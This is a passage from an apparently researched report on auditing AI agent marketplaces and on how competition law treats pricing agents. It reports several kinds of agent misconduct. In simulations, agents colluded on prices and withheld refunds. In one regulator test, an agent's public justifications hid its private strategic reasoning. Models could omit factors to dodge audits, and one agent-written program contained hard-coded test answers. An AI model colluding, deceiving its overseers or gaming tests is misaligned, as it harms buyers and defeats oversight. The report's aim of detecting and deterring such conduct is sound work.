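Knowing who operates an agent also helps when the agent changes. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that responds to a penalty on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters shifted. There is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as a new one, but the marketplace doesn't need one if penalties and complaints follow the operator.

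An agent may also serve parties other than its named principal. Stocker and Lehr call these "shadow principals" and give developers, platform providers and advertisers as examples. Suppose a shopping agent chooses $90 headphones over an equally good $70 pair because its platform earns a commission on the more expensive pair. If the record listed only the shopper as principal, this would look like just a bad choice. The auditor also needs to know who else pays the operator and for what.

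### Five conditions that link payment to delivery

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions, or invariants, that a correct x402 payment should satisfy, drawn from the x402 specification, earlier research on payment security and companies' documentation. The last column adds the records an auditor could compare to check each one.

| Invariant | What must be true | Records to compare |
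|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from that buyer to that seller | Delivery log and blockchain |
| Value consistency | The payment covers the agreed price | Quote and payment |
| Context binding | The buyer's authorisation applies to one specific item | Request, authorisation and delivery log |
| Authorisation uniqueness | The seller accepts each authorisation only once | Authorisation numbers in the delivery log |
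| Execution conservation | If the work is costly to provide, the seller starts only after the payment is confirmed or locked | Start time and payment time |

These checks would require the seller of a one-cent weather forecast to store the price, the item, the authorisation number, the start time and a pointer to the payment.

All five invariants mainly protect the seller. They require a payment for every delivery but don't require that every paid order be delivered, so they could all hold in a market where some buyers pay and receive nothing. They could also hold for all of a self-dealer's 9,000 fake sales. An auditor should use them to match up the records before testing for fraud.

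In *PACT*, a proposed internet standard, Sharma (2026) argues that existing protocols for agents move tasks and money but do not tie the work to the payment and to proof of completion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, observes that releasing money only when a program has run correctly does not establish that the work meets a subjective standard. For example, a translation program can run exactly as declared and still produce a clumsy translation.

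### Correct calculations from false information

Records can also prove that an agent followed its pricing rule even when the information it used was false. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) examines this problem in a theoretical model. Suppose a seller promises to charge 20% less than its agent's estimate of an item's value. If the estimate is $100, the price is $80. A technical proof could confirm that the promised software received $100 and returned $80. But if the seller had entered $130, the software would have returned $104, and the proof would have been just as valid.

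The agents may also honestly disagree about what the item is worth. If the buyer's agent values it at $90 and also insists on keeping 20%, it will pay at most $72, and the two agents fail to trade even though both follow the same rule. Xie concludes that proof restores trust only if it covers the point in dispute. Proving that the seller's agent followed the rule could only rule out an unauthorised markup. To justify its price, the agent could prove that it really received evidence of a high value.

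Xie therefore separates four kinds of evidence: what the principal authorised, which data were used, whether the promised code produced the offer, and whether later feedback concerns the same transaction. A claim about a current price needs the first three. Xie multiplies their coverage to get a benchmark for the whole claim, so if each covers 90% of what it should, the benchmark is 0.9³, or about 73%.

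*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) gives a working example of the same limit, an agent on a public blockchain that acts on data from one designated source. The system proves that the source signed the data and that nobody reused an old message, but it explicitly does not prove that the data is true. An auditor would have to check the data against another source.

An agent's signature on a result also does not prove that it did the declared work. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking whether the declared process produces the recorded output. If an auditor re-runs 100 randomly chosen steps and every result matches, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all the steps would fail. This works poorly for models that give different answers to the same input. An auditor also cannot verify a whole chain of agents if nobody can check one of them,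 however well the others can be checked.

### Who has to share records with whom

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, and can inspect them all. Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can inspect the others' agents on its own authority. In open environments, such as x402 trade on a public blockchain, there is no central authority. The report's main message is that the available controls, and who can use them, depend on the tier.

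A marketplace with many independent operators would usually be federated, so its rules would have to require them to share records before a dispute arises. To investigate a suspected cartel of sellers, an auditor would need roughly the following:

| Who holds the records | What the auditor needs | Why others should not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | All bids, including losing ones, plus messages and operators' identities | Rivals could use the bids to police a cartel |
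| Payment company | Payers, recipients, amounts, times and refunds | The payments reveal customers' spending |
| Sellers' operators | Instructions, model versions and memory logs | They reveal pricing strategies |
| Sellers | Costs and delivery records | Costs are often trade secrets |
| Buyers | What they ordered and received | Orders may reveal business plans |

Giving everyone access to the full record could make collusion easier. Idowu and colleagues cite the European Commission, which had container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding price intentions because the announcements signalled future increases to competitors. They also suggest changing agents' pseudonyms over time so that agents can't form stable partnerships. The marketplace would then have to store which agent used each pseudonym so that audits remain possible.

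They also recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion. In a federated market, this is also a reason to make the auditor independent of the marketplace, which would otherwise have to question sales that earn it fees.

### Private bargaining and confidential instructions

Agents that bargain over their own channel may leave no shared record. If the buyer's log lists an agreed price of $80 and the seller's lists $95, an auditor with only those logs can't tell which is genuine. The agents could avoid this by signing each offer together with a fingerprint of the previous one, so that either side could later produce the whole exchange.

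This works when the two sides have opposing interests, because each wants proof of what the other promised. Two sellers that agree to fix prices would both prefer to leave no proof. A marketplace can require them to use a logged channel, but can't stop them from also using another. If they do, the auditor has to rely on their bids and prices, or on one of them confessing. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding the first agent that reports a cartel and supplies its logs, as competition authorities do with companies. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents might make false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

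The auditor also needs the principals' instructions, as with the second snowboard in Project Deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents in simulated negotiations for invented people, concludes that an agreement "does not certify faithful representation".

Those instructions are also the most sensitive part of the record. A seller that learned a buyer's maximum price could charge exactly that. To prevent this, the operator could deposit a fingerprint of the instructions before bargaining begins and reveal the text only to an auditor in a dispute. The operator should add a long random number to the instructions before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise a seller could try every price from $1 to $1,000 until one matched.

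In some cases, the auditor may not need the secret. Xie suggests that a protocol could calculate how far an offer exceeded a buyer's limit without revealing the limit. Messages are harder to protect this way, because an auditor often can't know in advance which sentence will matter. Deleting logs after a month would protect privacy but prevent an auditor from comparing prices before and after a cartel formed.

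Sellers may not solve these problems voluntarily. In Xie's model, they provide too little verification when they ignore the inspection costs it would save buyers, and they can provide too much when it mainly helps them charge more.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a seller could gain $90 by faking customers. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the seller is caught and pays. If the seller keeps the gain either way, cheating earns *G* − *pF* on average. It stops paying when

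*p* × *F* > *G*.

If cheating gains $90 and the penalty is $300, the chance of being caught must exceed 30% to make cheating unprofitable. If the auditor also takes back the $90, cheating earns (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F* on average, where *p* is the chance of being caught, *G* is the gain and *F* is the penalty. The chance then need only exceed *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*), or about 23%.

*Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) uses the second version to calculate the minimum audit rate that stops a participant from lying. It adds a safety margin in case the gain is larger than the auditor thinks. With a $10 margin, the required rate in this example is (90 + 10) ÷ (90 + 300), or about 26%. If each audit costs $20, auditing costs an average of $5.13 per seller. The result assumes that an audit always detects the lie and that the auditor has credibly committed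 to the rate in advance and can collect the fine.

In practice, *p* is much lower than the audit rate. If an auditor examines half of all sellers, detects 60% of the cheats it examines and collects the penalty from half of those, *p* is only 15%, and the penalty must exceed $600. Collecting the penalty is especially hard when an operator can abandon one identity and open another. Agoragentic took a $5 deposit from the seller with 30 suspicious customers. That amount would not deter anyone who expected to gain much more.

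*Tempting the Agent* describes a scheme in which an agent puts up a stake proportional to the value it handles and loses that stake if caught misbehaving. If cheating gains 10% of the value and the chance of detection is 25%, the stake must exceed 40% of the value to deter cheating. Honest sellers would have to tie up the same amount, which could exclude small ones.

False accusations hurt honest sellers and also weaken deterrence. If an honest seller has a chance *f* of paying the same penalty, cheating raises its chance of paying by only *p* − *f*, so the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *F* > *G*. With *p* at 30% and *f* at 5%, the penalty has to exceed $360 instead of $300.

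An auditor can also weaken deterrence by letting the reports it receives determine what it checks. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the auditor mostly checks the factors a model reports as important, the model can avoid scrutiny by leaving one out. If enough checks go to factors chosen regardless of the report, the model does better by reporting honestly than by reporting nothing, although it might still gain from partial distortion. This is a reason to audit some market sales at random, including those that no screen has flagged.

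### More monitoring, and more concealment

More automated monitoring doesn't help if staff don't have time to review the alerts. The test in the first section flagged 90 of 100 self-dealers and 495 honest accounts. If staff can review only 100 of those 585 flags, chosen at random, a self-dealer's chance of being caught falls from 90% to about 15%. A looser cut-off that flagged 95 self-dealers and 990 honest accounts would lower it to about 9%.

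*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that regulators who invest only partially in AI monitoring can create congestion instead of deterring misconduct. It also argues that when human review is scarce, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

Offenders can also respond to audits by hiding better. In an invented example, 100 sellers could each gain a different amount by cheating, from $1 to $100 in $1 steps. A seller who is caught pays a $300 penalty but keeps the gain. An audit catches 60% of those who cheat openly. A seller can spend $30 on concealment, for example by funding each fake customer separately, which lowers the chance of being caught to 20%. Each seller chooses whatever earns it the most on average.

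| | 20% of sellers audited | 50% of sellers audited |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of cheating openly | $36 | $90 |
| Average cost of cheating with concealment | $42 | $60 |
| Sellers who cheat | 64, all openly | 40, all with concealment |
| Cheats caught | About 8 | 4 |

Raising the audit rate deters 24 sellers from cheating and leads the other 40 to conceal it. The auditor now catches fewer cheats than before, only four. If it still believed that audits catch 60% of cheats, it would estimate from these four cases that the market has about 13 cheats, when it has 40.

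Better evidence would deter more cheating than further audits of the same quality. If the auditor still audited half of all sellers but could trace funding well enough to catch 40% of concealed cheats, cheating would cost $90 whether or not it was concealed, and only ten sellers would cheat. But software could make concealment cheaper. If concealment cost $6 instead of $30, sellers would conceal even at the 20% audit rate, and 82 of them would cheat. Jin and colleagues similarly find that a regulator's threshold for deterrence rises when firms can use AI to reduce the cost of redesigning what they do.

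The figures in this example are hypothetical rather than experimental. They are based on the assumption that sellers know the audit rate, care only about average profit and all face the same cost of concealment. Sellers would cheat less if they overestimated the risk, and more if they expected to change their names before paying.

### Agents' responses to penalties and oversight

AI agents may not weigh penalties this way. The operator usually pays the fine, so the agent has no reason to account for it unless its instructions or training require it to. Some evidence suggests that agents break rules for profit. Harvard Gazette (2026) reported on a simulation in which agents ran a vending-machine business for a year with instructions to maximise profit. The agents withheld a customer's refund and colluded on prices, although nobody had told them to break rules or told them not to. Eugene Soltes,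 who led the study, called the misconduct deliberate. If he is right, a penalty that an agent knows about and counts against its profit could change its behaviour.

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing platforms and learned to collude. When the researchers penalised any platform whose price exceeded the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero at high penalties. But the penalty was part of the formula the programs learned from, and it applied automatically, so the result is only weak evidence about occasional audits of language models.

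*Oversight is Not Compliance* tested language-model pricing agents under a simulated regulator. The best intervention depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 moved its prices to the competitive level when the regulator could veto them, and DeepSeek-Chat V3 moved its prices below that level when the regulator could require revisions. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every intervention, and in its notes it treated the regulator's cap as a limit to stay just below. A marketplace would therefore have to test its rules on each model its sellers use, and again after each update.

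Agents in the experiment also showed "cosmetic compliance", in which their public justifications left out strategic reasoning found in their private notes. An auditor who collected only the public justifications would have missed that reasoning.

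## What can this evidence prove in law, and against whom?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly prohibits agreements between rivals, not high prices, so a case depends on how the sellers arrived at their prices. An auditor might prove that two sellers' agents keep prices high by punishing every price cut and still have no evidence that anyone broke the law.

### Agreement and parallel conduct

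Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A seller that raises its price hoping its rival will follow has not agreed to anything, even if the rival does follow. US courts call this conscious parallelism and treat it as lawful. Before they infer an agreement from parallel prices, they look for "plus factors", such as communication between the rivals or conduct that would have cost a firm money unless its rivals did the same.

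The standard of proof rises as a case proceeds. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. To get to trial, plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. At trial, a civil plaintiff must show that an agreement is more likely than not, and a prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A screen whose flags are correct 3% of the time can help an investigator decide where to look, but its flags alone can't meet any of these standards.

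EU law reaches somewhat further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. Telling a competitor about planned prices can be enough. However, each firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. Court-appointed experts had found that the pulp market's structure could explain the producers' similar price announcements.

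### Agents that agree on prices in messages

Suppose a translation firm's agent proposes to a rival firm's agent that neither firm quote below $118, and the rival's agent accepts. US law treats price-fixing between rivals as illegal per se, meaning that a court does not ask whether it did any harm. *COLOSSEUM* describes "collusion on paper", in which agents made plans that gained them nothing. Such plans could therefore be illegal between competing firms, although buyers would have to show a loss to recover damages. A proposal that nobody accepts is not an agreement, but the US Federal Trade Commission has treated some invitations to collude as unfair competition.

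A firm that agrees with a rival to fix prices is still liable if software carries out the agreement. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371. Trod and a rival had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon, and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. People had made that agreement, however, and it is harder to hold a firm responsible for one its AI agent entered without any person at the firm knowing.

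In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, then acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, asked what changes when a conspirator sends an autonomous agent to coordinate with other conspirators' agents. He answered that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". An executive who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices is therefore as exposed as one who fixes them personally. Glad's answer helps less in a case like the simulated auction, where sellers proposed minimum prices although they were told only to maximise profit. If nobody at either firm read the messages, a prosecutor would struggle to identify the human decision. Glad also said that he was not previewing a theory for criminal charges.

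A fine on the firm is easier to justify in the EU. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant under the firm's direction or control, and conclude that the firm is liable for illegal pricing the algorithm carries out. The comparison also fits negotiating agents well, though the Commission did not write the guidelines with them in mind.

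The auditor must also show that the message arrived. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about capping discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they had publicly objected, reported it or shown otherwise, for example by regularly giving larger discounts. But proof that the administrator sent the message was not enough to show that an agency knew of it. A signed receipt from the recipient's system would help to prove that the firm knew of the message, though a court would still have to decide whether a firm "knows" what only its agent has read.

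### Agents that reach high prices without communicating

If two firms independently deployed programs like Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, which kept prices high without exchanging messages, a US court would probably find no agreement between the firms.

More economic evidence may not help establish an agreement. A forced-deviation test could prove that each agent retaliates, and a regret audit could show that each seller passed up profitable price cuts. Passing up those cuts looks like acting against the seller's own interest, which is a plus factor, but a seller that independently fears retaliation would do the same. US courts therefore give little weight to evidence that shows only that rivals react to one another. An agent's note about avoiding a price war is weak evidence for the same reason.

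An auditor would do better to find out how the firms chose their agents. If managers at both firms agreed to deploy agents that match each other's prices, that would be an ordinary agreement between people. Glad lists "follow-the-algorithm understandings" among arrangements that could be illegal per se. A settlement with the large US landlord Greystar takes a similar approach. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina bars Greystar from agreeing with other landlords, "expressly or tacitly", to use a particular pricing product.

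The UK's competition authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that competition is not working, even if the sellers have made no agreement and broken no law. In 2014, its predecessor found that cement producers were coordinating without an agreement, and required one of them to sell a plant. In a similar investigation, the authority could use forced-deviation tests and price indexes directly, because it would only have to explain why prices were high. It could not fine the sellers for their past prices.

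### Rival firms that use one supplier's model

Lawyers compare a shared supplier to the hub of a wheel, its customers to the spokes, and an agreement among the customers to the rim. If there is no such agreement, the supplier just has a separate contract with each customer, and US courts generally weigh the harms of those contracts against their benefits. An agreement among the customers can make the arrangement price-fixing between rivals, which is illegal per se and potentially criminal.

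US courts have ruled differently on pricing software. Glad contrasts *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, where a court in Seattle let a per se claim proceed in December 2024, with two cases about hotel pricing software, *Gibson v. Cendyn* and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*. The courts dismissed the hotel claims mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

The Justice Department believes that shared data can supply the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, which is the agreement among competitors. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026), the department argued in 2023 that competitors fix prices when they knowingly combine sensitive, non-public information in an algorithm, rely on the algorithm to set prices and expect their rivals to do the same. In 2025, it argued that this can be price fixing even if the competitors don't always use the algorithm in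 the same way.

Glad applied this reasoning to language models. He observed that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, according to their published terms of service, so a model could become a hub if competitors knew that it was learning from their confidential data. However, developers often promise business customers that they will not train on their data, so an auditor needs to know which terms each firm accepted and whether the supplier's model combined the firms' data. Suppose the model recommends that firm B charge $112, but recommends $104 when the auditor re-runs it without firm A's private costs. The difference shows that A's data raised B's recommended price. The auditor would still have to prove from contracts, sales presentations or messages that A knew the model was learning from the firms' confidential data.

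### The RealPage cases

The best-known dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose products recommend rents to landlords. The U.S. Department of Justice and several states sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two theories of agreement. In the first, the landlords and RealPage agreed to share and use sensitive data. In the second, they agreed to use software they knew would align their prices. The department alleged, for example, that the software's built-in "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents.

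RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved the deal. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use non-public data from competing properties.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
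- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and each must set its own rules for accepting recommendations automatically.
- A monitor will oversee compliance for three years.

RealPage also can't fill gaps in competing properties' histories with the same borrowed data or artificial demand curves. This restriction is relevant to AI agents because it covers prices that align through common inputs, even when no rival's secrets are involved. But it is a term RealPage accepted, not a ruling that common inputs are illegal. The department also based the data limits on the facts of the rental market, so 12-month-old data isn't necessarily safe for a pricing agent to use in another industry.

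RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice did not require the company to admit wrongdoing and binds only those two parties, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. In September 2026, states were still arguing that their own claims had survived the settlement (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters settled separately with dozens of landlords for about $360 million, and a judge approved those settlements in October (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

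A ruling in New Jersey may matter more for AI agents. Koenig (2026) reported in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that the state's claims could proceed because the state had alleged that all but one of the landlords largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. A firm that lets a supplier's agent set prices without approval has ceded even more control. But the state still has to prove its allegations.

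### New laws on pricing algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology that two or more persons use and that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Because the data need not be secret, the definition might cover two sellers whose agents run on the same general-purpose model and read each other's public prices. But *AB 325* prohibits using such an algorithm only as part of a conspiracy, or when someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendation. A marketplace that threatened to hide sellers who rejected its recommended price could be liable for coercion even without any agreement among the sellers.

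AB 325 could have a larger effect on separately deployed agents through its rule on complaints, which applies to any alleged violation of California's main competition law. A complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) describes this as more permissive than the federal standard. More plaintiffs may therefore reach discovery, where they can demand the agents' messages, instructions and reasoning text, though to win they will still need to prove an agreement.

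New York's law covers only residential rents. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a "coordinating function" as collecting prices or similar data from at least two separate landlords, processing it by computer and recommending rents or other terms. Subsection 2 prohibits facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by operating software that does this. Subsection 3 treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement. The landlords don't need to have been in contact, so subsection 3 could apply to a landlord whose own AI agent reads public listings and suggests a rent. The wording might not cover an agent that sets the rent itself, because the definition refers to recommendations.

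On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred New York's attorney general from enforcing subsection 3. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), the judge objected to that breadth because the subsection did not distinguish between public and non-public data. She treated the recommendations as commercial speech protected by the US constitution, but called the decision a "close call", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports. The attorney general asked her to reconsider on 14 October, and RealPage had opposed the request by the end of the month. The order does not affect subsection 2 or lawsuits by private plaintiffs.

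New Jersey's FAIR Act, which Lowenstein Sandler also describes, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It prohibits covered "coordinators" from facilitating agreements or parallel pricing among landlords, but only where competitors' non-public information is involved.

| Rule | Common pricing software | Separately deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes, if the rivals agreed | Only with evidence of an agreement |
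| EU Article 101 | Yes, if the rivals agreed or knowingly coordinated | Only with evidence of coordination |
| California's AB 325 | Yes, with a conspiracy or coercion | Mainly through the easier standard for complaints |
| New York, subsection 2 | Yes, if it facilitates an agreement among landlords | Only if someone facilitates such an agreement |
| New York, subsection 3 (attorney general currently barred from enforcing it) | Yes, even with public data | Possibly, if the agent recommends rents based on rivals' data |
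| New Jersey's FAIR Act (from July 2027) | Yes, with non-public data | Probably not, if each agent uses only public data |

### Too little reach, or too much?

A columnist in Mint has held both of the main views on whether competition law can deal with pricing agents. Nine years ago, he expected algorithms to learn to collude and thought the law would be ill-suited to address it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considered the same problem in 2017 and asked whether the legal concept of an agreement needed to change. Now that agents are in use, the columnist worries instead that existing doctrine may apply too broadly.

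The earlier worry still looks right for agents that never communicate or share data. If each independently learns to punish rivals' price cuts, buyers pay more and there may be nobody to sue. Some economists would widen the definition of an agreement to cover this. The usual objection is that a court couldn't tell sellers how to comply, since it can't sensibly order them to ignore their rivals' prices. Hartline and colleagues' regret audit partly answers this objection, because a court could order sellers to use software that passes the audit.

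The law is more likely to overreach when rivals use the same model. Many sellers will build agents on a few popular models and know that their competitors do too. If that knowledge were enough to establish an agreement, buying a popular product could be a crime. Glad's test is narrower because it requires firms to understand that their non-public data will shape their rivals' prices. New York's subsection 3 drops that condition, so as the judge read it, a landlord could break the law by following a consultant's advice based on public rents.

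The gap for silent agents therefore seems more serious than the overreach, at least as courts now apply the law. Market investigations like the UK's could address that gap without treating every user of a popular model as a conspirator.

### Who answers for an agent's conduct

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't pay a fine or go to prison. Its principal is usually the easiest party to hold responsible. In most US states, the law allows electronic agents to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Prompers, Ford and Plötz of the law firm Linklaters argue that a company can't escape liability in competition cases on the grounds that an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the result.

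Liability is less straightforward when a separate operator runs the agents. In *VM Remonts* (2016), a company's outside contractor had also helped rival bidders. The Court of Justice held that the company was liable if it controlled the contractor, if it knew of the rivals' anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. If courts apply the same test when an outside operator runs agents for several rivals, a principal that had read reports of agents fixing prices might struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the conduct.

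A marketplace or model developer can be liable if it helps to organise the collusion. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had organised meetings for chemical cartels, although it sold no chemicals. But the consultancy knew it was helping the cartels. A developer that only supplies a model to two sellers is much less likely to be liable, unless it pools their data or learns of the collusion and continues to help. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from December 2026, would not help buyers who only overpaid, because the rules exclude purely financial losses.

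Individuals can also face charges. Glad noted that engineers, data scientists and product managers may be witnesses in an algorithmic case, but may also face personal liability. They have a reason to come forward, since his division announced its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, in January 2026.

Gaps in the record can change who is liable and what they are liable for. If five sellers with matching bids turn out to have one owner, they are generally a single firm under US competition law and so can't conspire with each other, although they may have defrauded the buyer. If a principal's instructions are missing, an auditor may be able to show that the agent agreed to a price floor but not that the principal asked for one, a gap that matters most in a criminal case.

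Under US federal rules, if a firm in a civil case fails to preserve electronic records it should have kept, intending to deprive the other side of them, the court may presume that the records were unfavourable to the firm. Careless deletion has milder consequences. It is unclear how a court would treat an agent that deleted its own messages without anyone asking it to.

### Fraud and broken contracts

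Self-dealing is mainly a matter of fraud. US securities law bans trades that create a false appearance of activity without changing who really owns the security. An auditor who establishes value closure has shown something similar, but x402 payments buy data and services, not securities. Rules on market manipulation are more likely to apply if someone inflates payment counts to raise the price of a digital token. Otherwise, a fraud case needs a deception that mattered, an intent to deceive and usually an attempt to obtain someone's money or property. An auditor can't show these from the Base ledger alone. A case would be much easier to bring against a seller that used fake customers to earn an "Audited" badge and then relied on the badge to charge strangers, if the auditor could identify the seller's operator.

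Gamed tasks usually fall under contract law, where the buyer often doesn't have to prove intent. If the contract for the program that worked only on its 20 test invoices required a program that copies figures from invoices, the seller breached the contract, whether its agent cheated or was just bad at programming. If the contract required only that the tests pass, the seller can argue that it delivered what it promised. The buyer could reply that US law requires good faith in carrying out a contract, and that a program containing the 20 expected answers evades the purpose of the deal. English law has no general duty of good faith, so the buyer would depend more on the contract's wording and on the duty to provide services with reasonable care and skill. Under either law, the written specification may help the buyer more than proof of what the agent intended.
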